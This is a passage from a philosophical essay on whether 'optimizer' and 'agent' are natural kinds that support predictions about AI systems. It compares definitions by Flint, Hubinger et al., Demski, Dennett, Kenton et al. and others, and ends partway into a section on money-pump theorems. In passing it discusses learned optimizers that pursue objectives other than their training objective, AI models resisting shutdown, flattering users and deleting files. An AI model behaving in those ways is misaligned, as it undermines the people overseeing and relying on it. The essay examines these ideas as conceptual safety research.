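Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, the "basin of attraction", to a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The system includes both the thing that optimizes and the thing it acts on, so in the square root example it is the whole computer. The basin has limits even in this simple case, although Flint says that the first guess can be any number. A guess of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero, a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of 2, and a guess of 30 moves further away at every step.

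A team of builders with their materials and a plan is also an optimizing system. If you remove a wall during the night, they will rebuild it the next day. A satellite isn't one, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit if you push it into a new one.

Flint compares optimizing systems in three ways:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand, and how large they can be.
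- **Duality** is how clearly we can separate the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. This is easy with a robot moving a vase. It isn't possible with a growing tree.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. A change to a few memory cells could make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no such change would generally make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

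By this definition, a ball in a valley is an optimizing system, though a weak one. It rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier would stop it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. Flint sees a continuous range between these cases and no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that don't.

A reviewer commenting below the essay objects that Flint has redescribed what mathematicians call an attractor. The reviewer says that using the definition to mark out the risks from AI would also mean including pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning. An agent can reach its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas the ball reaches the bottom only because of the shape of its valley.

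### Searching internally

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal structure. The system must search through possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that it represents explicitly. A route planner that compares journeys by length would qualify. Gradient descent also qualifies, since it searches through possible settings of a neural network's parameters for ones that score well on the training objective. An image classifier trained by gradient descent generally doesn't qualify, even though it is very good at its task.

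The definition is designed to address the worry that training might produce a network that runs a search of its own, with an objective that differs from the one used in training. Hubinger explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP why looking at behaviour isn't enough. Suppose we train a program on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. A program that looks for exits and one that looks for green arrows will behave identically in these mazes, but they will go to different places in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle. This is Goodman's puzzle about "grue" again, and Hubinger hopes the program's internal workings will help us choose between the two predictions.

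If a network searches for ways to achieve an objective, we have a reason to expect it to keep pursuing that objective in unfamiliar situations. This prediction is much more informative than "it will tend to recover from disturbance". But Hubinger and colleagues say they are assuming that search makes coherent objectives likely, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. So even a network that meets the narrow definition may not keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations.

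### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, has two well-known counterexamples to a simpler definition, under which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better met than it would be if the system didn't exist or its parts were randomly scrambled. The first is a bottle cap, which would count as optimizing for keeping water in the bottle because more water would escape without it. The second is your liver, which would count as optimizing for your bank balance because you couldn't earn money without it.

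Yudkowsky's definition excludes the bottle cap, since describing it as a rigid object that fits the bottle predicts everything relevant about it. The definition probably excludes the liver too, because it requires that there be no better description, and a description of how the liver removes toxins and makes proteins predicts what it does far better than "it is trying to make money". Flint, however, thinks that the definition might include the liver.

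On Flint's definition, a bottle cap does not count as an optimizer because the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, and any drop that gets out has no tendency to return. Flint rejects the question of whether a person's liver is the part that does the optimizing, because it is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The optimizing system is the person earning money together with the surrounding economy.

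The third definition gives the simplest answer, which is that neither the cap nor the liver is an optimizer. The cap doesn't search through any options, and as far as anyone knows the liver doesn't either.

Arguments about AI usually concern whether a particular network is an optimizer, but Flint's definition applies to the network together with its surroundings, and Flint warns that "is X an optimizer?" may have no answer. For example, if a company with an AI system reliably reaches its sales targets, we couldn't conclude from this that the AI system would pursue those targets somewhere else.

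In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan describes a case that the simpler definition gets wrong in the opposite direction. A fairly good Go player is thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to them, the champion Shin Jinseo is standing behind them, ready to take over if they vanish or start playing really badly. Removing the player would make their side more likely to win, so the definition implies that the player isn't optimizing for a win. Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case correctly. The internal-search definition does too, because the player is comparing possible moves regardless of who is standing behind them.

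### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process tries options and finds out how good each one is, and only its final choice matters. Some computer programs design things this way. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to correct its course as it flies and can't go back to try another path.

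The distinction affects how we measure optimization power. For a selection process, we can compare the option it chose with others in the set it was searching. A missile takes only one path, so we have to decide what it might have done instead, and different assumptions give different numbers of bits.

Demski thinks that the definition by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection but leaves out control. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without comparing options. Plants resemble very complicated thermostats and achieve a great deal without any apparent search. A chess program is a controller because it gets only one attempt at each game, but it also uses selection, choosing each move by searching through possible continuations. Demski says that the best way we know to make a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, but suspects that systems start to resemble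 agents before they contain a search.

Demski tries several precise versions of the distinction between selection and control, but none quite works. Perfect information about each option doesn't separate the two, because some search algorithms lack it and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Whether only the final result matters doesn't separate them either, because natural selection acts on animals whose lives matter at every stage. Demski ends by suggesting that the two terms may describe ways to analyse a system rather than types of system. If so, they help organize our thinking but don't divide "optimizer" into two natural kinds in the way that chemistry divided jade into jadeite and nephrite.

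Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, draws a similar distinction between selective and predictive optimization. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic because the susceptible ones die, whereas a hacker breaks into a computer by predicting what will work. A commenter on the essay connects this with Demski's distinction, but the two differ on searching through a tree of possible moves. Demski considers this a clear case of selection, while Douglas classes it as predictive because the program uses predictions about where its moves will lead.

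Douglas's version has the advantage of being testable. A system that predicts the effects of its actions should still pursue its goal in new circumstances, at least as far as its model of the world is accurate. The products of selection should often fail there, and they needn't intend the results they reliably achieve. Douglas supports this with examples rather than measurements, and says that most real cases mix the two. Commenters disagreed about whether gradient descent, which has no population of competing candidates, belongs with selection.

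### The definitions compared

The table applies the three definitions to eight systems. Some verdicts are the writers' own, and the others follow from the definitions. "Disputed" means that writers disagree or that the definition leaves room for argument.

| System | Hits a small target, with no better description | Recovers from disturbance | Searches internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | No | Yes, weakly | No |
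| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Tree | Disputed | Yes | No |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Language model | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

A tree is a very improbable arrangement of atoms, but a botanist might predict its growth without treating it as an optimizer. Under Flint's definition, a tree is a good example of an optimizing system because it can grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down at the base. Hubinger and colleagues don't count plants as optimizers because plants follow rules of thumb that evolution has already selected.

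Natural selection is hard to classify under both Flint's and Hubinger's definitions. Flint calls life on Earth an optimizing system, but it isn't obvious what its target set would be. The traits that help an organism reproduce change with the climate, its competitors and its predators, so the target set changes too. A population in a stable environment fits Flint's definition better.

Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimizer whose objective is, roughly, to spread an organism's genes. But nothing in evolution represents this objective explicitly. Animals reproduce or they don't, and nothing calculates a score, whereas a programmer who trains a network has to write the objective down. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the comparison with evolution is only an "evocative analogy" and won't stand up to intense scrutiny.

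The same paper counts humans as optimizers. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett replies that the first paper's definition clearly excludes them, because most of the optimization people do is implicit. Both seem partly right. Someone choosing a flight may well compare prices and times, but hardly anyone catches a ball by comparing possible movements of the hand. A person may therefore be a search-based optimizer only during some activities. If so, predictions based on search should work only for those activities.

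Whether a language model counts as an optimizer depends largely on how people use it. Flint says that a network that identifies faces by passing an image through its layers is not an optimizing system, and a model that gives a single short answer looks similar. But if a model can write code, run tests and try again when they fail, the model and its tools together may recover from many kinds of disturbances. It may also be easier to predict that the code will pass the tests than to predict the code itself, and Yudkowsky calls Stockfish an optimizer for the same kind of reason. Whether there is any search inside the network is a separate question, which researchers have to answer by examining the network.

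### Too broad or too narrow?

The table suggests that we learn very little from calling an AI system an optimizer if the definition is broad enough to include a ball in a valley. We learn more if the definition requires internal search, but that definition may exclude natural selection, the example from which people draw many of their conclusions about AI.

Flint's definition illustrates the problem with broad definitions. If something is an optimizing system, we can predict that it will return to its target after certain disturbances, but we had to know that already to apply the term. We also can't infer that a system that recovers from one kind of disturbance will recover from another. For example, the ball returns after a push but can't get past a barrier.

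Flint's three properties also don't occur together reliably enough to form a cluster. A tree can survive the loss of its trunk, but it is hard to retarget, and we can't separate the part that optimizes from the rest of it. A robot is easy to retarget and to separate from the vase it moves, but one wrong bit in its memory could disable it. These examples give us no basis for guessing whether a new system is retargetable if we know only that it is robust.

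A narrow definition could include natural selection if we dropped the requirement that the system represent its objective. But Demski points out that the simplest selection process is a filter, which accepts some things and rejects others. Without the requirement, it's hard to see why a sieve that separates sand from gravel wouldn't be a very basic optimizer. Requiring repeated rounds of variation and selection would exclude the sieve, but the category would then cover evolutionary processes rather than things that search for ways to achieve an objective.

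The dilemma damages some arguments less than others. Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution with the process that trains a network, and human brains with the network that results. These comparisons require the two design processes to have something in common, and likewise the two things they produce, but they don't require evolution and a trained network to belong to the same category. An argument does need that wider category if it goes directly from "natural selection is an optimizer" to a conclusion about how a trained network will behave, and nothing in these definitions supports such a category.

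The best reply to the dilemma is that optimization comes in degrees, and that the interesting predictions concern only systems that optimize strongly and are easy to retarget. The ball is not such a system, so it doesn't count against those predictions. There are also theorems about retargetable systems, which makes the idea that they have something in common worth taking seriously.

I think this reply deals with the ball, but it depends on being able to say which systems are strong, and we don't have a scale that works for all of them. Temperature is a good scale because any two objects at the same temperature, whatever they are made of, exchange no net heat when you put them together. Ten bits of optimization in a chess game and ten bits in a cattle-breeding programme don't seem to share any comparable consequence.

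Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay noticed related problems. A climber that finds the top of the only hill in a landscape can score as many bits as one that finds the highest of many peaks, although the second task looks much harder. The measure also ignores how many attempts a process needed. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* says that natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Two such designs could be equally improbable, and we could not tell from the number of bits which process could adapt to a new problem within a day.

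The reply is also less helpful with natural selection. Evolution has produced extremely improbable things, so it is a strong optimizer by Yudkowsky's measure. But it isn't retargetable in Flint's sense, since no microscopic change would make it favour something other than successful reproduction. Dog breeders redirect it, but they have to choose which dogs mate in every generation, whereas changing a few words of a language model's instructions can give it a different task. If the predictions apply only to strong systems that are easy to retarget, language models that carry out long tasks are better candidates than evolution, and the evidence for those predictions has to come mainly from other strong, easily retargeted systems.

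## Evidence from definitions: which systems count as agents

"Agent" is narrower than the broadest sense of "optimizer", since nobody calls a ball in a valley an agent. But researchers define "agent" in at least as many ways as "optimizer". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science alone. The most permissive, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, is that an agent is anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies, since it has a thermometer and a switch.

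Stricter definitions differ particularly on whether four systems count as agents: a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a firm, and a language model run as an agent. In the last case, a program repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it chooses (such as running code or sending an email), and returns the results until the model finishes the task.

### Systems that maintain themselves

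*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency. First, the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A living cell does this by producing its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up one "workplace" only because we find it convenient to group them.

Second, the system must be an active source of its interaction with its surroundings, though it needn't supply the energy. A gliding bird, for example, uses the wind's energy but steers with slight movements of its wings. Someone who dives off a cliff falls in the same way as someone who slips, but the diver's own muscles started the fall.

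Third, the activity must follow a goal or norm that comes from the system's own organization, so that the system can succeed or fail by its own standard. A planet's motion doesn't meet this condition, because it can't fail to follow the law of gravity.

Two cases that meet only some of the conditions show why Barandiaran and colleagues require all three. The tremors of Parkinson's disease originate in the patient's body but serve no norm of the patient's. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions because it builds and repairs itself, it drives its own movement, and sugar is good for it, since it needs food to survive.

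A thermostat isn't an agent under this definition, because people built it and chose its target temperature, and its existence doesn't depend on keeping the room warm. A firm comes closer to qualifying, because the definition allows networks of social habits as well as chemical reactions. A firm's sales pay its staff, the staff make what it sells, and the firm will close if either part of this cycle stops.

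In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. Engineers and hardware keep a model in existence, its developers choose the measure of error that shapes it, and it reacts to prompts instead of initiating anything. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools, memory and planning methods help with the lack of initiative, because a model can then write its own next instructions, but they think the other two problems remain.

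They say that a model never realizes it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it. That claim is out of date, because models trained to reason now often correct themselves before they finish an answer. This doesn't undermine their main point, since a model can be good at catching errors without having anything of its own at stake.

The definition supports some substantial predictions. A system that has to act to stay in existence must obtain energy and materials, repair damage and avoid what would destroy it. These tendencies occur together because they have a shared cause, as Boyd's account of natural kinds requires. Language models don't currently have to act to stay in existence, so if they resist being switched off, there must be some other cause. The definition also gives a reason to watch for AI agents that have to earn the money for their own servers. Such an agent would be much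 more like a bacterium in this respect, even if the model inside it were unchanged.

### Organisms only

In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) groups these three conditions with accounts that ground agency in biology. But Barandiaran and colleagues say that being alive is sufficient but not necessary for agency. They contrast their view with that of Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, who define minimal agents as chemical systems that actively control the conditions they need to maintain themselves.

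One argument for counting only organisms as agents comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. In his view, an artefact is a single thing that persists over time only because people recognize and remember it as one, while an organism has its own identity because it must keep remaking itself to continue. Organisms also share ancestors and a need for energy, which makes them a good category for induction.

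The drawback is that this definition excludes firms and computers from the start. If "agent" means a kind of organism, we can't predict what AI systems will do from facts about agents, or from the fact that AI systems are not agents. For example, a language model that doesn't meet this definition could still delete a company's files.

### Systems that we predict best by their goals

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we can predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up, from what it was designed to do, or from what it wants and believes. He calls the third approach the intentional stance. If you know that a colleague wants to catch a train and thinks the lift is broken, you can predict that they will take the stairs, even if you know nothing about their neurons. On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. Yudkowsky's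 test for optimizers is closely related. Stockfish passes it because we can predict its wins better than its moves.

Laurent Orseau and co-authors gave the idea a mathematical form in 2018, in a paper called Agents and Devices. They describe a "device" directly, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" by what it is trying to achieve. Then they use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each sort of description is, given the system's behaviour:

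odds of agent over device after observing = odds before × (probability of the behaviour if agent ÷ probability of the behaviour if device)

Suppose a toy robot is crossing a grid to a charger and finds another route when someone blocks its path. To use invented numbers, if the agent descriptions together gave this detour a probability of 0.2 and the device descriptions gave it 0.02, an observer who started with even odds would then favour "agent" by ten to one, a probability of about 91 per cent. A thermostat would probably be classed as a device, because the very short rule "switch on below 20 degrees" predicts everything it does. Two observers can disagree, because the answer depends on which rules and goals they consider and how plausible they find each one at the start.

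Firms often meet this standard. Fourie describes Christian List's view that an agent has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. List holds that we can't make sense of what firms, courts and states do unless we treat them as agents. Manuel Velasquez objects that only people have intentions, and that a firm merely carries out those of its members, so we can speak of its goals only "as if" it had them. This is a serious objection to blaming firms, but a weaker objection to predicting what they do. If a chain of shops reliably matches its rivals' prices, we can forecast its next price cut whether or not the chain itself has intentions.

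The intentional stance often works for language models run as agents too. If we ask one to make a program pass its tests and its first fix fails, we expect it to try another. Predicting behaviour in new situations is harder. The stance's success shows that behaviour so far has fitted a goal, but other goals may fit it equally well, as in Hubinger's maze example. We therefore also need some evidence about what produces the behaviour.

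### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) proposes a causal definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently.

If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room even colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the changed effect of its actions, so it doesn't count as an agent. But the thermostat and the engineers who designed it do count as an agent when considered together, because the engineers would have wired it the other way round if switching the machine on cooled the room.

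Bacteria give mixed results. Some swim towards chemicals they can't digest, which suggests they respond to the chemical whatever its effects. Others steer by the state of their own metabolism and would change course if a food stopped nourishing them. A firm passes if it would drop a product that no longer sold. A language model passes at least some versions of the test, because it can change how it uses a "delete" command when told that the command now makes a backup.

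Of the four definitions, this one deals most directly with new situations. But a system can adapt to one sort of change and not another. A model that copes with a new tool may still flatter users who have made clear they want criticism. So we have to specify the change before we can make a prediction.

| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium | Firm | Language model run as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
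| Maintains itself and acts by its own norms | No | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Is an organism of a certain sort | No | Yes | No | No |
| Is best predicted by its goals | Barely | Weakly | Often | Often |
| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | Not without its designers | Some would | Yes | Yes, for some changes |

The first two definitions count the bacterium as an agent but not the language model, and the last two come close to reversing that. This makes it easy to switch between meanings of "agent" in a single argument. Suppose someone argues that agents protect themselves, because anything that must maintain itself has to, and then argues that a language model is an agent because we can predict its behavior from its goals. Both claims could be true, but they don't imply that the model will protect itself, because they use "agent" in different senses.

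### Frame-dependence

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the question of whether a system is an agent has no answer until we make certain choices, which they call a reference frame. They adapt the conditions in *Defining Agency* into four criteria and argue that each depends on such a choice. Their main example is the thermostat.

To judge whether a system is an agent, we have to choose its boundary. The thermostat could be just the unit on the wall, or it could include the boiler. It could even include the person who sets the dial, in which case the goal comes from inside the system. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network, we can count the whole network as the agent, or count only the last few layers and treat the rest as part of its environment. Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang showing that the choice of boundary can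 change important properties, such as which policy is best for the agent.

One way to define an agent is as a source of action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the ball and its operator seem to be the source of the event, and the wall doesn't. Making this precise requires a causal model, and we have to choose its variables. If a model of a house includes only the temperature, the thermostat and the heater, the thermostat looks like the source of the heating. If we add the owner's decisions and the designers' plans, the thermostat looks more like an intermediate cause. Kenton and co-authors acknowledge that their method finds agents only relative to a choice of variables.

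We can describe any system as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always outputs "20 degrees" behaves exactly as if its goal were to output "20 degrees". We could likewise say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. One goal even fits every possible system, because if all outcomes are worth zero, every action is optimal. We therefore need a further principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.

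Whether a thermostat adapts depends on which changes in behaviour we decide to count. A working thermostat responds to the temperature, but it always follows the same rule.

Since a system has to meet all four criteria to be an agent, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself is relative to a frame.

Their first step conflicts with the paper they build on. Barandiaran and colleagues also notice that observers can draw boundaries wherever they like, so they require an agent to draw its own. Otherwise, they say, an observer would have to make the agent a distinct individual, a second observer would have to do the same for the first, and so on forever. Their test for whether a set of processes forms an individual doesn't mention an observer. Each process must depend on at least one of the others, help to sustain at least one of the others, and run down if isolated. The chemical reactions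 in a cell pass this test, but a thermostat's parts don't. Frame-dependence is therefore much more convincing for thermostats and software than for cells, although an observer still has to decide what counts as one process.

The argument is also weaker for clear cases than for doubtful ones. To show that a system's status depends on the frame, we need one plausible frame in which it meets all the criteria and another in which it doesn't. We can easily find both for a thermostat, but it is harder to think of a sensible frame in which an alert adult choosing a flight isn't an agent. Abel and colleagues make their claims about "nearly all" or "many" systems, which is consistent with a category that has both clear members and borderline cases, as species do.

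### The comparison with velocity

Agency could still be useful for prediction even if it depended entirely on the frame, as velocity does. If a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour relative to the road is behind another travelling at 30, a cyclist ahead of them moving in the same direction at 20 will measure their speeds as 30 and 10. The cyclist and someone standing by the road are both right, and the laws of motion work equally well in both frames. The two observers also agree that the gap between the cars is closing at 20 kilometres an hour, and therefore about when the faster car will hit the slower one.

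For agency to be relative in this harmless way, we would need a rule for translating a description of an agent from one frame to another, as we can translate speeds by adding or subtracting the cyclist's. We would also need generalizations about agents that hold in every suitable frame. We don't have either yet, and Abel and colleagues leave the mathematical definition of a reference frame for future work. So "agent" could still be a natural kind even if agency is frame-dependent, but the comparison with velocity doesn't show that it is one.

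The choice of frame may be less arbitrary for agency than the comparison suggests. The road's frame and the cyclist's give equally good predictions, so choosing between them is arbitrary, but some frames for agency give better predictions than others. We can predict what a working thermostat will do when someone opens a window if we assume its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, but not if we assume a goal under which everything is worth zero. If our purpose is to predict, we have a reason to prefer the first goal. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame, but they don't develop the idea.

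Researchers who report a finding about an AI agent should also state the frame they used, including what they counted as part of the agent. If a language model is reliable only when a program checks its work and makes it try again, then "this agent is reliable" is true of the model and program together, but may be false of the model in another product.

### "Agency is not a natural kind"

A post on the forum LessWrong, where many people who work on AI safety write, denies outright that agency is a natural kind. Its author, SJ_Beard, agrees that agency is one of our most useful concepts for prediction. It lets us ask what we would do in someone else's place, and the answer is often right. But it is a "lens" that simplifies a mess of impulses, emotions and rules of thumb. In SJ_Beard's view, people who treat agents as a fundamental type of thing tend to assume that a real agent would maximize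 utility, meaning that it would always choose whatever scores best on a single scale of value. They then see humans as imperfect versions of this ideal and expect AI systems to move towards it. (The post also disputes the money-pump argument, which says that agents who don't maximize utility are open to exploitation.)

In the comments below the post, SJ_Beard compares agency with Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Suppose surgeons transplanted each half of your brain into a different body, and both patients woke up with your memories and character. Parfit thought that once we knew how the patients' minds and bodies were connected to yours, there would be nothing further to discover about whether either of them was you. "Same person" is a convenient summary of those facts, and it stops being useful when facts that usually occur together no longer do. SJ_Beard thinks that "agent"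 is a similar summary of how a system makes decisions and acts on them, and that it works well between humans but may mislead us about AI.

This comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the post's title. A category can summarize other facts and still support induction. Water is just its molecules, but we can predict when it will boil. In everyday life, "same person" also supports very reliable predictions, because memory, character and body nearly always stay together. Parfit's cases are puzzling because they separate these features. The predictive value of "agent" therefore depends on how often the facts it summarizes occur without one another in AI systems, which the comparison can't show.

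One commenter asked what standard for natural kinds the post was using. They said that by Quine's standard, agency is a useful concept within our scientific framework and qualifies as a natural kind as much as various other concepts in biology do. SJ_Beard answered that a natural kind should have a clear boundary, or depend on a clear property that things have to some degree. That would exclude biological species, which have neither. The commenter's standard seems closer to what induction needs, but a concept's success in biology only shows that it works for organisms, and the dispute is about extending it to language models.

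The same commenter said that the post argues against utility maximization, not agency, since several theories of agency don't involve maximizing utility. SJ_Beard largely accepted this, but suspected a "hidden assumption" that agents will inevitably try to become rational. If so, the post argues against a prediction about agents, which we can reject while keeping the category.

SJ_Beard also gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who reportedly told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This advice was useful because it made them careful, but it was no evidence that uranium had goals. Similarly, treating an AI system as a scheming agent may be a sensible precaution for a company deciding what access to give it, even if that is a poor description of how the system works.

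### A cluster with no sharp edge

A third position is that agents form a real cluster that doesn't need a sharp definition. *We are confused about agency* compares agency with biological life. Living things share some principles, such as evolution by natural selection, and obey the same thermodynamic limits, but they work by many different mechanisms. The essay suggests that agents also solve common problems in similar ways, within certain hard limits.

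In the discussion that followed, someone listed about twenty things and asked which were agents. The reply was that agents are "an empirical cluster" with shared properties such as learning and planning, and that it would be better to discuss the safety-relevant properties of particular systems than to argue about borderline cases. In the same reply, dogs, nematode worms, Amazon and a language model were classed as agents, a thermostat as a very weak agent or not one at all, and the United Kingdom as something that is only sometimes useful to treat as an agent. Evolution by natural selection was classed as not an agent, although it is a standard example of an optimizer.

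We can use a category like this without a definition, as doctors did when they diagnosed many diseases long before they could define them. But a good classification may hide how little we understand. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that Linnaeus classified plants and animals a century before Darwin explained why they formed those groups. A biologist of that time could have thought the subject was well understood even though it lacked its most important idea.

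A cluster can do without a sharp edge, but learning, planning and the other properties do have to occur together.

### Profiles in place of a category

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the single category by rating AI systems on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5.

- Autonomy is how far the system can act without a person's direction or control.
- Efficacy is how much it can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is.
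- Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple goal directly to balancing many subgoals and, at the top, generating new goals.
- Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

They rate four systems: AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program; ChatGPT-3.5, the original chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later language model that can operate a computer; and Waymo's self-driving cars.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
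|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles are useful for governance, which is what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed them for. A self-driving car needs strict physical safety tests because its efficacy is high, and a general-purpose assistant needs checks in many different fields. We can set both requirements without deciding whether either system is really an agent.

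The profiles are less useful for induction, because the same score can describe different kinds of system. The efficacy rating combines the size of a system's effects with the type of environment. A system with limited effects on the physical world scores 3, and so does one with moderate effects that reach the world only through human intermediaries. We therefore can't infer that two systems will cause similar problems because they both score 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that a single model's profile can vary hugely with its tools and environment, so some scores describe a product more than the model inside it.

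### Do the dimensions vary together?

If "agent" is a cluster, a system that is high on one dimension should usually be high on the others. The four profiles are too few to settle this, but they show what the evidence would look like. The correlation between two sets of ratings is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one rises exactly as the other falls. Across the four systems, the correlation is 0.94 between efficacy and goal complexity, but −0.43 between autonomy and generality. For example, the Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four but less general than ChatGPT-3.5, which is the least autonomous.

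None of these figures deserves much weight. With only four systems, even the correlation of 0.94 between efficacy and goal complexity falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also depends heavily on one debatable score. AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because the rules of Go limit what it can do. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that it has complete mastery of the game, and their scale gives 3 to a system with comprehensive control of a simulated environment. Changing AlphaGo's score to 3 would lower the correlation to 0.43. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also chose the systems to illustrate different profiles, which could make the dimensions look less connected than they are. A proper test would need many systems chosen without regard to their profiles, independent raters, and measurements of particular traits, such as goal-directedness.

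In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect a cluster. They list seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations about the value of actions, making decisions, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this without outside control. Each agent is a point in a space with these seven dimensions, and groups of nearby points might be different types of agent. A sponge larva scores low because it can't plan, although it can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room also scores low.

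Chai and Railton call the seven capacities a connected "functional kind", because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. An animal gains nothing from being able to represent a predator if it can't act on what it perceives. In evolution, then, improving one capacity can make another more useful, which would tend to keep them together.

Some of the connection, though, comes from the definitions. Chai and Railton define expectation as a combination of representation and goals, so any system with expectations must have the other two, and finding all three together is not a discovery about agents. A test of the cluster would look for links that the definitions don't guarantee, such as whether systems that plan well are also harder to interrupt.

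The evolutionary reason to expect these capacities to cluster also applies less directly to AI, because developers can add them separately. Barandiaran and Almendros list five kinds of additions that turn a chatbot into what companies call an agent: extra memory, methods for planning, methods for checking its own work, tools, and other models to work with. For example, a model can write an excellent plan for moving a company's data without having any way to carry it out.

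However, customers will pay for systems that finish long jobs unaided, and such systems generally need memory, planning and tools at once. The dimensions may therefore vary together among the most popular products, and we could use "agent" to make predictions about those. But this correlation would depend on what customers want and what developers choose to build, so we couldn't rely on it for a system deliberately designed to plan without being able to act.

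## Evidence from theorems: what follows from being an agent

A theorem would be firmer evidence than a correlation that depends on what customers want. If someone proved that anything meeting a certain definition of "agent" must have property P, we could expect P in any AI system that met the definition, even one that shared no history or materials with the agents we already know. The number of independent examples we had seen would no longer matter.

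We would still have to check that a system meets the theorem's assumptions, just as we check that something has wings before applying the rule about lift. With theorems about agents, most of the uncertainty is about whether a real system meets those assumptions.

Writers on AI have used theorems to argue that capable agents will maximize utility, that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and that competent agents must have learned how their environment works.

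### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It owns A and will pay a dollar to trade what it has for something it prefers. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B. The agent accepts each time and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend expected utility theory as a standard of rationality.

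An agent maximizes expected utility if we can give every outcome a number so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. For example, a coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0 is worth 5, so the agent would rather have a certain 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent in this way if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

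- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

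Money pumps are supposed to explain why a capable agent would meet the conditions of this theorem, which itself doesn't involve losing money. An agent that didn't meet them could end up paying for something it already had. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for the first three conditions and weaker support for Continuity.

A common reply to the money-pump argument is that a clever agent would see what the trader was doing and refuse the first trade. Dougherty (2013), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, designs a series of deals to answer this reply. But Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, so it doesn't by itself predict how AI systems will behave. A system might have circular preferences about styles of poetry and never meet anyone who exploits them. To predict that its preferences won't be circular, we need a reason to think that training or competition would remove such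 preferences.

### Preferences with gaps

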